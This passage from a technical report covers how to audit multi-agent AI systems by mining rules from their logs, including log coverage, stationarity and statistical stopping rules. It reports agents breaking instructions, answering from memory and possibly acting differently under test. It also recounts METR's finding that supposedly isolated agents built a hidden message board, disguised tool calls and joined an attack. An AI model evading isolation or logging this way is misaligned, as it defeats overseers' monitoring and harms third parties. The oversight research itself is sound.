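Learning a separate automaton for each agent avoids this problem, but no single automaton can then show that the team merged a failing patch, because the failed test belongs to the TestRunner's automaton and the merge to the Committer's. A model of the whole team has to combine the agents' states. Four agents with six states each have 24 states when modelled separately but 1,296 possible combinations, many of which may never occur in a log of a few hundred runs.

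ProbGuard's expert questions could keep the number of states small. Two yes-or-no questions, whether the current version has passed its tests and whether Security has cleared it, give only four states for the whole code-review team. But somebody has to know which questions to ask, and the auditor may have turned to mining because nobody had written that knowledge down.

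## From a broken rule to an audit finding

A mined rule describes what a team of agents usually does, while an audit asks what the team should do. A habit can be harmful, and an exception can be correct. All four combinations can occur in the code-review team:

| | Wanted | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | The Committer merges only after a passed test. | Security always clears a patch before it has finished scanning it. |
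| Irregular | The Orchestrator asks a person to approve a change to the login code, in 2 of 200 runs. | The Committer merges without a Security report, in 1 of 200 runs. |

Mining can separate the rows of this table but not the columns.

### When the fault is the rule

Suppose Security clears the patch before finishing its scan in all 200 recorded runs. The miner then outputs the rule that "Security clears" always precedes "Security finishes scan", with a support of 200 and no exceptions. New runs with the same fault satisfy this rule, so they raise no alarm. When a developer repairs the agent, the first run in which Security waits for its scan breaks the rule and raises an alarm.

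An agent can break an instruction so regularly that a miner would accept the violation as a rule. Sharma and colleagues examined customer-service agents that were allowed to write to the customer or call a tool, but not both in one message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this instruction in 128 of 140 traces (91%). If the event labels distinguish such messages, a miner with a threshold of 0.90 would accept the rule "every trace contains a message with both text and a tool call".

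In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) asked language models to locate functions and classes in 16 public code repositories and gave them tools for reading the files. With the ordinary prompt, every answer from Qwen3.5-397B contained at least one name, path or number that appeared in none of the tool results, although about half the answers were correct. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that the models answered from memory. A miner can't detect this fault from such a log, because the log contains no properly supported answer.

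Checking new runs against mined rules therefore detects changes in behaviour, which may or may not be faults. To find a fault that occurs regularly, an auditor can compare the mined rules with written ones, or compare the rules mined from two groups of runs.

### Checking a new run

How soon an auditor can be sure of a breach depends on the type of rule:

| Rule | When a breach is certain | Records needed |
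|---|---|---|
| A always precedes B | A B event occurs with no earlier A event | The B event and its causal past |
| A is never followed by B | A B event occurs after an A event | The B event and its causal past |
| A and B are always concurrent | The later event of an ordered pair occurs | That event and its causal past |
| A and B are never concurrent | Both events of an unordered pair have occurred | The clocks of both events |
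| A is always followed by B | The run ends | The whole run |

The Committer can check "pass always precedes merge" by itself, using information in the messages it has received. In Bollig's framework, it can then block the merge or ask a person to decide. An auditor who collects the records centrally has to allow for delays. A merge with the clock [1,1,1,1] came after one TestRunner event. Until the record of that event arrives, the auditor can't tell whether the pass is missing or only late.

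Checking a never-concurrent rule requires causal data from all the agents involved. Suppose Security sends a second report while the Committer is merging. The merge has the clock [1,1,1,1] and the report has [1,0,2,0], so the two are concurrent, which breaks the rule that no Security report is concurrent with a merge. Neither agent could have known this when it acted. The Committer finds out when the report arrives, too late to prevent the breach. To prevent it, the agents have to coordinate in advance. For instance, Security could send a message promising no more reports on this version.

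Elkoussy and Perez check always-followed-by rules only after the run is over. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that enforces the written rules of add-on skills for agents, also checks these rules at the end of the run, but it blocks a tool call immediately if a precondition is missing.

A deadline gives an earlier warning. AgentLTL, Elkoussy and Perez's rule language, can require one tool call within a set number of steps of another. If every recorded clearance came within 12 Security events of the assignment, an auditor might set the limit at 20. But this is a new, stricter rule, and a slow but correct scan can break it.

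### Comparing mined rules with written ones

Putting the mined rules next to the written ones can give four results:

- A rule is on both lists, so the recorded behaviour agrees with the instructions.
- A rule is written but not mined. Either the agents broke it or the log never tested it, and the rule's support shows which.
- A rule is mined but not written. It may be an accident, or a safeguard that nobody has documented.
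- A mined rule contradicts a written one, as when Security must finish its scan before clearing a patch but always does the reverse. This is how a fault present in every run comes to light.

The written rules may be scattered through long prompts. AgentPex, a tool from Sharma and colleagues, collects them. For the airline agent, it extracted 68 rules about output and 36 about the order of steps. It also lists forbidden pairs of tool calls and limits on the values passed to tools, and it predicts a plan for each task.

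Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 traces from three models, with GPT-5 mini as both extractor and judge. Of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet traces that had a perfect score on the benchmark, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. Checking a trace took about nine model calls and 139 seconds, and cost about two cents.

The evidence that AgentPex's verdicts are correct is limited. Human annotators checked 15 verdicts about output rules and agreed with all 13 that reported a violation. With so few cases, the true share of violation verdicts that are correct could plausibly be as low as 79%. The annotators checked only two verdicts that reported compliance, too few for a good estimate of how many violations AgentPex misses.

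Rules about order may be especially hard for a language model to judge. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that language models used as judges struggle with patterns that extend over many steps. It is probably better to have the model extract an ordering rule and an ordinary program check it. AgentPex's forbidden pairs are already in a format that a program can check.

Mining would find patterns of behavior that no prompt mentions and show how often each written ordering rule held across the whole log. AgentPex checks only one trace at a time, but it can check a single run of a new system, when there is nothing to mine yet.

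AgentLTL needs no model as judge. A person or program writes each rule as a formula in temporal logic and gives it a weight, and a program checks the trace. The compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

Suppose the code-review team has three rules: a pass must come before a merge (weight 4), Security must scan exactly once (weight 3), and the merge must name the right patch (weight 1). A run that breaks only the first rule scores 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. The score is useful for comparing systems, but an auditor also needs the list of broken rules.

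Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 artificial procedures with loops, branches and lists, running each model 360 times. The tools did simple arithmetic and had neutral names, so the models couldn't guess the procedure from them. All seven models did worst on checks of the order of the whole sequence of calls, passing 11% to 69% of them, compared with 86% to 98% of the checks on the number of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of its runs but passed only 15% of the sequence checks.

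Some of these breaches may be harmless. Elkoussy and Perez note that models sometimes batched calls that the procedure lists one after another. They also derived each task's rules from a single correct run, which can turn an incidental order into a requirement. Mining many correct runs would help, because an order that varies between them would not become a rule.

Elkoussy and Perez expect domain experts to write the formulas, and mining could also reduce that work. "Pass always precedes merge" becomes ¬merge W pass, which means that no merge happens before a pass. AgentLTL's shorter form, Before(pass, merge), would be a mistake because it is false whenever either event is missing, so it would penalise every run in which the Committer rightly rejects a patch.

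Concurrency rules don't carry over as easily. AgentLTL puts all calls in one sequence, and its current rules don't cover coordination between agents, so an auditor would have to check never-concurrent rules separately.

Enforcing rules during a run can lower compliance even when the rules are correct. Blocking forbidden calls with a warning raised compliance in five of seven models, in one case from 0.789 to 0.961, but slightly lowered it in the other two. A stricter setting that ended the run after repeated violations lowered compliance in three models. A mined rule that holds only by accident would do more damage, so an auditor should have somebody approve each mined rule before using it to block calls.

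### Intended and unintended variation

Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, compared mined behaviour with written instructions for a small team of agents built with CrewAI, a framework for multi-agent systems. A Decomposer breaks a formula into steps, a Calculator computes each step with arithmetic tools, and a Manager delegates the work. The Manager's instructions forbid it to call tools itself.

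The team of agents ran 290 times on the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, so the differences between runs couldn't come from the task. Fournier and colleagues labelled each event with its agent and tool, then used process mining, which reconstructs business procedures from records, to draw diagrams of the runs. They searched these diagrams for splits, points where runs continue in different ways. They call a split intended if the instructions provide for it and unintended if it arises from the model's unpredictability.

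To tell the two apart, Fournier and colleagues took one split, in which either the Calculator or the Manager did the addition after the division. They described this split to a language model and asked for a matching passage in the instructions. The model returned a passage on the order of operations, which explains why an addition follows but not why two different agents perform it. The researchers had to notice this gap themselves.

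The Manager called arithmetic tools in most of the runs. A miner could easily have classified this as normal, and only the instructions show that it was a fault. The diagrams also showed a rarer oddity, in which the Calculator called the tool for evaluating parentheses because the model had added parentheses to a formula that has none.

Fournier and colleagues then gave the Manager an empty list of tools, but it still called some. After they also tightened the wording of the task and of the Manager's role, only the Calculator called tools. They don't report how many runs they made after each change, so they could have missed an occasional call by the Manager. They also inferred their "causal" diagrams from timestamps rather than messages, so the diagrams don't establish causal order between the agents.

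### Comparing two groups of runs

Comparing versions works best with satisfaction rates. Suppose all 200 merges by the old version of the code-review team had an earlier Security report, and 199 of 200 by the new version did. An exact miner drops the rule for the new version, but this is weak evidence of a lost safeguard, because a single exception among 400 merges is equally likely to fall in either log if the versions behave alike. If ten merges lacked a report and all ten came from the new version, chance alone would produce that split less than once in a thousand times.

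Changing the language model can have a similar effect to changing the program. In the traces that Sharma and colleagues studied, o4-mini changed accounts seven times without first checking the customer's identity, and the other two models never did. A rule that the check comes first would therefore have held for those two models and failed for o4-mini. A learned state machine can miss such differences. *Automata from Agent Traces* found that a single state machine perfectly fitted the runs of four chat models on the same customer-service benchmark.

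*AgentAssay* (2026) compares versions without using rules. It condenses behaviour, such as the pattern of tool use, into a list of 14 numbers and tests statistically whether two versions differ. This can show that something has changed, but the auditor still has to find out what, whereas a broken rule points to the two steps to examine.

An auditor may also find useful rules by comparing successful runs with failed ones. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) reports that successful web-browsing agents check the state of the task before declaring it complete, while failed ones tend not to. In customer service, successful agents establish the relevant facts before doing anything irreversible. Both patterns can be written as always-precedes rules.

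A difference between successful and failed runs may result from success rather than cause it. *Gym-Anything* (2026) compared 701 successful runs of computer-using agents with 2,280 failed ones and found steps that save or export a file in 52% of the successes and 33% of the failures. The paper attributes this gap to successful agents reaching the final stage more often. Requiring every agent to save a file would not make the failing agents succeed.

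Hard tasks can also distort the comparison. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that failed runs were longer than successful ones for every coding agent it studied, by 14% to 112%. But across 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were 10% longer than failed runs on the same task. Agents fail more often on hard tasks, which also take more steps. For the code-review team, the fairest comparison would use repeated runs on the same patches.

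### What a finding contains

A finding has to let somebody else check the breach and decide whether it matters. For a merge without a Security report, it might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | A Security report always precedes a merge. Mined from the log; no prompt requires it. |
| Support | 180 earlier merges, with no exceptions |
| Violating run | Run 214. The merge has the clock [1,1,0,1]. |
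| Agents involved | The Committer merged while Security was still scanning. The Orchestrator had assigned the patch to both checkers. |
| Human judgement | A fault: the patch changes the login code, so the scan matters. |

The clock is useful evidence because the breach is a missing event, and the zero in third place shows that no recorded Security event came before the merge. *Insights Generator* (2026), which uses language models to investigate large sets of traces, requires an exact quotation from each trace and an explanation of how it supports the claim. It rates support for a pattern as strong above 100 traces and weak below 20.

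A single mistake can break many rules. The merge in run 214 would also break any rule that a clearance comes before a merge. If the log records the start of a scan only when the scan finishes, the merge would break "Security starts its scan always precedes merge" too. An auditor should report these violations together as one finding. Sharma and colleagues describe the same problem in AgentPex, where overlapping rules can penalise one action twice.

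The finding should name every agent involved and the information available to each, because the agent that took the last step may not have caused the problem. Finding the cause is hard even with dedicated tools. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, which checks traces against hand-written conditions with the help of a language model, then picks the step that best explains the failure. On 58 failed runs from hand-built agent systems, AgentScope found the right step in at most 34% of cases.

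Reviewing a violation can also reveal a problem with the rule. Some of the agents in Sharma and colleagues' study added $248 and $259 themselves instead of calling the required calculator. The sum was right, and whether the breach matters depends on why the developer wanted the calculator used. Li and colleagues found 34 confirmed violations in 216 runs of published skills. One exposed a defect in NVIDIA's written specification, and the maintainer acknowledged it.

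If the auditor and the developer agree that a mined rule matters, the developer should make it an explicit condition, because so far the Committer has followed it without being required to. A coding agent can help write the condition, but its work needs testing. When Bollig had one write a condition about another agent's test history, two of three attempts went smoothly. In the third, the condition first checked the wrong agent's history, and the coding agent corrected it only after its own tests failed.

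## What the log must cover

A rule can fit every recorded run and still be false of the system, because a log is only a sample of what the agents can do. Coverage is how much of the system's possible behaviour the log contains, and it depends on three things:

- **Recording:** the log contains every relevant event and every channel through which the agents exchange information.
- **Variety:** the runs include the kinds of task and the conditions that the system will meet in use.
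- **Number:** there are enough runs for less common behaviour to appear.

In the code-review team, a gap in any one of them can produce a false rule:

| Gap | What happens | False rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The Committer merges urgent patches untested, through a shell command that the instrumentation misses. | Pass always precedes merge |
| Variety | All the logged patches correct spelling in the documentation, so Security never objects. | Pass is always followed by merge |
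| Number | Security objects to a passing patch in 1 run of 50, and the log has only 20 runs. | Pass is never followed by reject |

Collecting more runs of the same kind helps only with the last of these. The chance that no such objection appears is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, in 20 runs and about 2% in 200. Even ten thousand more runs would not make the shell command visible or, if they were all spelling corrections, give Security anything to object to.

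### Events and channels missing from the log

When the log omits an event, such as the untested merge, a safeguard can look stronger than it is. Omitting a channel, such as the shared file described earlier, can make ordered events look concurrent. If Security reads the test results in that file before it scans, the miner will still report that "pass" and "clear" are always concurrent, and an auditor could mistake them for two independent checks.

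Agents can also open channels that nobody planned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on another company.

The agents had built the board in the cache of a package repository, a server from which they could install software. They posted messages by creating folders there, which required no more permission than installing a package. Their transcripts recorded these actions only as requests to the repository. A miner that treated each agent's transcript as a separate run would never have compared events across agents. To find such links, an auditor has to treat every shared resource as a possible channel, whatever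 its intended purpose.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also checked how complete its records were. It drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. But most transcripts were missing small pieces, so they contained only a little over 90% of that activity. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, for instance by sharing files on outside services.

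The log may also record a different action from the one the agent took. METR found that agents disguised some tool calls as different commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were all small tests and easy to spot, but a miner that takes its labels from the recorded commands would have mislabelled those events.

An auditor of the code-review team can similarly check the log against the code base's history, which lists every merge regardless of how the Committer made it. The auditor picks 100 merges at random and looks for each in the log. If the log contained 97% of merges or fewer, the chance of finding all 100 would be below 5%. If one is missing, tracing it could reveal the shell command.

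### Tasks and conditions

To check for variety, an auditor can list the conditions that ought to affect the agents' behaviour and count the runs for each combination. For the code-review team, the tests can pass or fail, Security can clear the patch or object, and a corrected report may or may not arrive late, which makes eight combinations. The example rules came from a three-run log that covers two of them, since Security cleared every patch and no report arrived late. The auditor needs more runs to cover the other six. This method works only for conditions the auditor lists.

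The language model behind the agents is one such condition. *Automata from Agent Traces* learned state machines from one model's runs on customer-service tasks, then replayed other models' runs on the same tasks through them. Average fitness was between 0.962 and 0.990, compared with 1.000 for runs by the same model. The models shared most of their behaviour, but a log from one model still missed some of what the others did.

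How the runs were selected can also narrow a log. For the first part of its investigation, METR had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later provided an overlapping set of 1,196, found by searching for the board's address. Both searches made sense for studying the incident, but a miner run on the second set would produce the invariant that every agent uses the board, although OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same experiments.

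### How many runs are enough

*Automata from Agent Traces* derives a minimum number of runs for learning a state machine. A transition here means that one event type comes directly after another. Let r be the number of transitions the system can make, p the smallest probability that any one of them appears in a run, and d the accepted risk of missing at least one. If the runs are independent, the derivation has three steps:

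1. The probability that a given transition is absent from all N runs is at most (1 − p)^N, which is no more than e^(−pN).
2. The probability that at least one of the r transitions is absent is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is at most r × e^(−pN).
3. Setting this equal to d and solving for N gives

N = (1/p) ln(r/d).

For SWE-agent, the paper uses r = 51, p = 0.01 and d = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 51/0.05 is about 6.93, and dividing by p shows that the log must contain about 693 runs.

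The number of transitions, r, has little effect on how many runs are required. SWE-agent's 24 labels and 25 states allow at most 600 transitions, and even r = 600 would raise the requirement only to 940 runs. The probability p matters much more, because p = 0.001 would require 6,928 runs.

Nobody knows p, the frequency of the rarest possible transition, because that transition may never have occurred. An auditor has to choose a value, and the bound then covers only transitions at least that common. With 693 runs, a transition that appears in 1 run of 1,000 still has a 50% chance of being absent from the log. By the same formula, the 1,600 runs used to train the paper's SWE-agent model are enough to cover transitions that appear in at least 1 run of about 230.

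In practice, the log needs somewhat more runs. In the paper's measurements, dependence between runs raised the number needed by about 11% on average, which would make it about 770. The program also drops most transitions that occur only once in the log, a step the proof leaves out. A transition that occurs at most once per run must therefore appear in two runs, and the same calculation then gives about 920 runs.

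High replay fitness doesn't show that the log is complete, because fitness is an average over all events and rare behaviour hardly affects it. On SWE-agent, fitness levelled off within the first few hundred runs, while the state machine kept growing as rare commands appeared.

The same reasoning applies to mined rules, with false rules in place of transitions. The code-review team's six event types give 120 candidate rules. An auditor needs (1/0.01) × ln(120/0.05), or about 779 runs, to have a 95% chance of eliminating every false rule that at least 1% of runs break.

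### More runs can only remove exact rules

If a run breaks an exact rule, later runs can't restore the rule, because the exception remains in the log.

Until two event types have occurred in the same run, further runs can still add rules about them, especially concurrency rules. After that, further runs can only remove exact rules about the pair. If two event types occur together within the first 100 runs, the list mined from those runs therefore includes every exact rule about them that would remain after 1,000 runs, along with false rules that the next 900 would remove.

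The auditor can therefore check whether the log is large enough by plotting the number of remaining rules for these pairs against the number of runs. If the last hundred runs still removed several rules, the log is too small.

The check is less clear for a miner that tolerates exceptions, because more runs can also restore a rule. If a rule held on 8 of 9 occasions, its rate of 0.89 is below a threshold of 0.90. One more success raises the rate to 0.90, and the miner reports the rule.

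### Stopping when nothing new appears

Another approach is to collect runs until new ones stop adding information. Cohen and Maoz (2014), in *The confidence in our k-Tails*, developed this idea for k-Tails, an algorithm that learns a state machine from short sequences of consecutive events, whose length is set by k. They call a log k-complete if no additional run would change the resulting model. Checking this directly would require knowing every possible run, so Cohen and Maoz estimate the probability that the log is k-complete.

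*Have we seen enough traces?* (2015) applied the method to two more miners, Synoptic and one that mines scenarios in which one sequence of events triggers another. It reports that the method was sound in an evaluation on 24 models from nine sources. Known models suit such a test because the estimate can be compared with the right answer. The paper predates today's language-model agents, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

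Whether a log is complete depends on what the miner examines. In the earlier state machine example, the run "assign, fail, clear, merge" never occurred, although each of its transitions did. If the Committer later merges a failing patch through this sequence, a miner that examines pairs of neighbouring events finds nothing new. A miner that examines sequences of three would detect that "fail, clear, merge" is new. The run also breaks the mined rule "fail is never followed by merge". An auditor should therefore measure completeness for the rules the audit will use, since a simpler model can stop changing much earlier than those rules do.

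Busany and Maoz (2016), in *Behavioral Log Analysis with Statistical Guarantees*, turned the idea into a stopping rule. They wanted to save time on huge logs by reading only a random sample of the runs:

1. Pick a run at random from the log.
2. If it contains a sequence that no earlier run contained, set a counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
3. Stop when the counter reaches N.

With N = 130, the method is designed to give 99% confidence that the next run has less than a 5% chance of containing anything new. For 95% confidence, N is 73. An auditor can use the same rule to judge whether a log is large enough. If the counter never reaches 130, the log is too small for the 99% guarantee. The method works with any miner that can process runs one at a time, so for exact rules, a run can count as containing something new if it adds or removes a rule.

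The guarantee is modest. If each run has just under a 5% chance of showing behaviour that the log doesn't contain, a system that completes 1,000 runs a day could produce nearly 50 such runs daily.

Busany and Maoz tested the method on logs of 25,000 runs generated from models of four real systems, with 30 repetitions for each setting. They then checked how often the remaining chance of something new really was 5% or less:

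| Intended confidence | Consecutive runs with nothing new | How often the result met the target, by log |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 130 | 100% on all four |
| 95% | 73 | 91.6% to 100% |
| 85% | 40 | 31.1% to 95.5% |

The loosest setting did far worse than intended on two of the four logs. One likely reason is that the counter resets after every new sequence, so the method has many chances to stop too early on a log with many rare sequences. The strictest setting seems the safest choice for an audit.

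Some logs vary too much for the method to stop early. When Busany and Maoz examined the longest sequences in one of the four logs, 67.5% of the runs contained something new, and the method read all 25,000 runs without reaching its target. Logs of agents with many tools could also vary this much.

They also tried five logs from a telecommunications company, of 194 to 1,261 runs each. Many were too short for the method to stop, so the researchers copied the runs up to 128 times and shuffled them. This was reasonable for testing how the method handles large logs, but the copies contained no new behaviour. An auditor should watch for the same effect in ordinary logs, because if a team of agents repeats one easy task hundreds of times, the counter will soon reach 130. Busany and Maoz warn that their method isn't suitable for judging the quality of a set of tests, because test runs may not reflect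 how the system behaves in use.

### Estimating what is still unseen

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations (*Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman--Yor Process*, 2026).

For the code-review team, an observation can be a whole run, and runs are of the same kind if they have the same labels in the same causal order. An invented log of 200 runs might contain these patterns:

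| How often each pattern occurred | Number of such patterns | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 120 times | 1 | 120 |
| 50 times | 1 | 50 |
| 20 times | 1 | 20 |
| Twice | 2 | 4 |
| Once | 6 | 6 |

Six patterns occurred only once in the 200 runs, so the estimated chance that the next run shows a new pattern is 6/200, or 3%. The reasoning is that if the auditor set aside one of the 200 runs at random, there would be a 6 in 200 chance that its pattern was new, meaning it didn't occur in the other 199.

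A log can cover most runs while missing many patterns. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) estimates the total number of patterns with Chao1, a formula ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area. If f₁ patterns occurred once and f₂ occurred twice, the formula adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already seen. Here that gives 11 + 36/4 = 20 patterns. The log would cover about 97% of future runs but only 55% of the possible patterns. The nine missing patterns could include the failures an auditor most wants to find.

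The estimate can be badly wrong if the auditor uses it carelessly:

- In a small log, every pattern may happen to occur at least twice. Ten runs with one pattern six times and another four times give an estimate of zero, although ten runs can't show that nothing else will happen. *Determining Window Sizes* recommends a larger sample in this case.
- If the labels include patch numbers, every run is unique and the estimate is 100%. Occasional labelling errors have a smaller effect of the same kind, because they create patterns that occur only once.
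- If a program has already removed everything that occurred once, the estimate will be too low. The auditor has to count before filtering.

A single figure for the whole log doesn't show where the gaps are. *Generalization in Automated Process Discovery* (Reißner, Armas-Cervantes and La Rosa, 2022) describes an older measure that gives a separate estimate for each state of a model by dividing the number of different next steps seen in that state by the number of visits to it. If the log contains 100 clearances, followed by three different kinds of event between them, the estimate is 3%. If it contains only four late failure reports, followed by two kinds of event, the estimate is 50%. These figures are rough, but given the difference, the auditor should probably collect more runs with late failures.

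### Rare timings

A log can include every kind of task and still contain only the usual timings. Suppose the TestRunner and Security write to the same results file, and their writes overlap in 1 run of 2,000. The probability that a log of 1,000 independent runs shows no overlap is

(1 − 1/2000)^1000 ≈ 0.61.

A miner that compares timestamps would then report that the two agents never write at the same time. The auditor would need about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one overlap. Even 6,000 runs may not be enough if they all took place on fast, lightly loaded machines and the overlap requires a slow disk.

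Deliberate delays can make rare timings more common. If slowing down one agent makes an overlap occur in 1 run in 20, 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. These runs can show that an overlap is possible, but not how often it happens in normal use, so the auditor should keep them separate from the rest of the log.

Causal order reduces the problem, because a single run can show that two writes are concurrent even if they were minutes apart. But some causal relations also depend on timing. If messages usually arrive within a second, there may be no Security report concurrent with a merge in thousands of runs. The miner would then report that the two are never concurrent, although the workflow allows it.

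An auditor needs the time of each action to determine which actions overlapped. The transcripts in METR's investigation were often millions of tokens long, but they included only approximate start and end times for each agent's whole run. METR estimated the times of individual actions and checked its method against the exact times of 20 tool calls. The estimates were good enough to plot activity by the hour, but not to determine whether two writes that each lasted a fraction of a second overlapped.

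## What must stay the same between mining and use

Even a log that covers everything the code-review team can do describes the team only as it was during those runs. An auditor who checks later runs against the mined rules assumes that nothing relevant has changed since then. This assumption can easily be wrong for agent systems, because a developer can replace a model or rewrite a prompt in minutes.

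### Stationarity and independence

Let P_t(x) be the probability that run t produces trace x. The runs are stationary if, for every possible trace x, P_t(x) is the same for all mined runs and all runs checked later. Independence is a separate condition, which requires that the result of one run doesn't change the probabilities for another.

Suppose the test server breaks down on randomly chosen days, and every run on such a day fails. Before the day begins, each run has the same chance of failing, so the runs are stationary, but runs on the same day aren't independent. If instead every run starts from scratch, but the developer replaces the Committer's language model halfway through the month, the runs are independent but not stationary.

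Dependence makes a log less informative than its size suggests. If the runs come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same group, then N runs tell an auditor about as much about an average rate as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 200 runs in daily groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 19 runs. Recording on more days solves this problem. It doesn't help with a replaced model, because more runs of the old version only describe the old version better.

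Tests on held-out runs can miss changes in the distribution of runs over time. The high fitness in *Automata from Agent Traces* comes from a random split of the runs, so it is no evidence of fitness on next month's runs. An auditor with dated logs can instead mine rules from the earlier runs and test them on the later ones.

### What changes in an agent system

Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, name changes in prompts, tools and environments as causes of non-stationary behaviour in agents. The code-review team could change in these ways, among others:

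| Change | Example | Effect on the mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The new model clears patches before it finishes scanning them. | "Security finishes scan" no longer always precedes "Security clears". |
| Prompt | The developer exempts documentation patches from testing. | Some merges have no earlier pass. |
| Tool | A new test program reports success under a different label. | Every merge seems to lack a pass. |
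| Orchestration | The Orchestrator starts the security scan only after the tests pass. | "Pass" and "clear" are no longer concurrent. |
| Mix of tasks | More patches change the login code. | Security clears a smaller share of patches. |
| Memory | The Committer remembers 50 harmless patches and stops waiting for Security. | A rule weakens gradually, with no update to explain it. |

A change in the mix of tasks affects rates more than exact rules. In the earlier example, Security clears only half of the login patches. If those patches rise from 10% to 30% of all patches, the overall clearance rate falls from 95% to 85%, even though Security treats each kind of patch as before. A rule that holds without exception for every kind of task still holds when their proportions change, but it can fail when a new kind of task arrives.

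Memory breaks both conditions. The Committer's memory of earlier runs affects later ones, so the runs are dependent, and the agent's behaviour can drift as the memory fills. Clearing the memory before each run would make the runs independent, but the auditor would then be studying a different system from the one in use.

### One state machine for four language models

An auditor could keep most ordering rules after a language model upgrade if changing the model left the order of events intact. *Automata from Agent Traces* offers some support for this. It built a single state machine from the runs of four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on the same customer-service tasks in tau2-bench. The state machine fitted each model's runs perfectly. The paper takes this as evidence that, within these tasks, the surrounding software shapes the order of events more than the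 model does.

The perfect fit is weak evidence for that conclusion. The pooled state machine contains nearly every transition that any of the four models made, so it would fit all of them even if they worked differently. If one model always tested before scanning and another always did the reverse, the pooled machine would accept both orders.

Replaying one model's runs through another model's state machine is a better test, and the average fitness of 0.962 to 0.990 reported earlier suggests that the models share most of their transitions. The lowest figure comes from the airline tasks, where test runs averaged about 25 events, so on average roughly one event per run had no matching transition in the other model's machine. The mismatches may cluster in a few runs, but an alarm for every unfamiliar transition could still go off often after a change of model.

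The comparison also doesn't measure the influence of the software, because all four models worked in the same setup. A study would have to vary both the model and the software to find out which matters more, for example by running each model on the same tasks under two frameworks. The paper replayed runs from one dataset through state machines from another, and fitness fell to 0.51 or below, but those datasets differ in tasks and event labels as well as software.

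Two models can also follow the same permitted sequences at very different rates. One might merge without a Security report once in 1,000 runs and the other once in five, yet their logs would produce the same state machine if each contained enough of these merges. In *Statistical Log Differencing*, Bao, Busany and colleagues (2019) describe this weakness in their own earlier method for comparing logs of conventional software, which looked only for sequences present in one log and absent from the other. In their constructed example, a client program logs out directly after renaming a file 87% of the time in three logs and 43% of the time in three others, a difference that a comparison of permitted sequences would miss.

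The same order of events doesn't imply equal safety either. As noted earlier, even successful and failed runs on tau2-bench have the same transitions. *Automata from Agent Traces* also tested whether a failure predictor trained on one model's runs worked on another's:

| Tasks | Average AUROC, same model | Average AUROC, different model | Range across pairs of different models |
|---|---|---|---|
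| Airline | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.56 to 0.92 |
| Retail | 0.749 | 0.681 | 0.54 to 0.79 |
| Telecom | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.82 to 0.99 |

For the worst pairs, the predictor was little better than chance. The paper attributes the gap to failures that are partly specific to each model. After the model changes, an auditor can reasonably keep the old ordering rules as candidates but should measure their satisfaction rates again.

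### Behaviour in tests and in use

An agent may behave differently when a task looks like a test. Invented customer names or an unusually tidy code base could reveal the test, and the agent might then follow procedure more carefully than it does in real use. Rules mined from test runs would describe this careful behaviour, however many runs the log contained.

The auditor therefore needs logs from real use. Bao and colleagues name the comparison of laboratory and field logs as one application of their method. They compare the probability of a transition in two logs, and the same test works for a rule's satisfaction rate. If the rates are p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ occasions, the test calculates

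Z = (p₁ − p₂ − d) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

The auditor chooses d, the smallest difference worth reporting, so that a trivial difference in a huge log doesn't raise an alarm. At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if Z is above 1.64. Suppose the Committer waits for Security on 98% of 1,000 occasions in tests and 90% of 1,000 in use, and d is 0.05. Z is then about 2.9, so the gap is very probably larger than five percentage points. With only 100 occasions in each log, Z would be 0.9, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the gap was larger than that.

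A significant difference still doesn't prove that the agent recognised the tests, since real tasks may be harder. The auditor can narrow down the cause by copying real tasks into the test environment. If the Committer waits more often there than it did on the same tasks in use, the setting probably affects its behaviour. The copy has to be convincing, though, and real tasks may contain confidential data.

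### A year of invariants at a computing facility

Ahmed, Porter and colleagues tracked mined invariants in a conventional system over a longer period in *A Year of Automated Anomaly Detection in a Datacenter* (2020). They used the 2019 logs of 583 servers at CloudLab, a facility where researchers run computing experiments. Their invariants are ratios between counts of messages. For example, the logs might normally contain one message that a server has restarted successfully for every message that it has begun restarting. Ordering rules may become outdated faster or more slowly than such ratios.

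Mining each quarter separately gave 16, 17, 13 and 19 invariants, so at least four disappeared between the second and third quarters, and at least six appeared between the third and fourth. A core of patterns lasted all year, but Ahmed and colleagues conclude that administrators need to retrain the detector periodically.

Several things could explain these changes. The facility's software changed often, and its users kept starting new experiments. The last quarter also had 40% more daily server records than the one before, which can affect what a miner finds even if the system stays the same.

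### Comparing successive windows

An auditor can look for changes in the code-review team in a similar way:

1. Divide the log into successive windows with equal numbers of runs.
2. Mine each window with the same event labels, minimum support and threshold.
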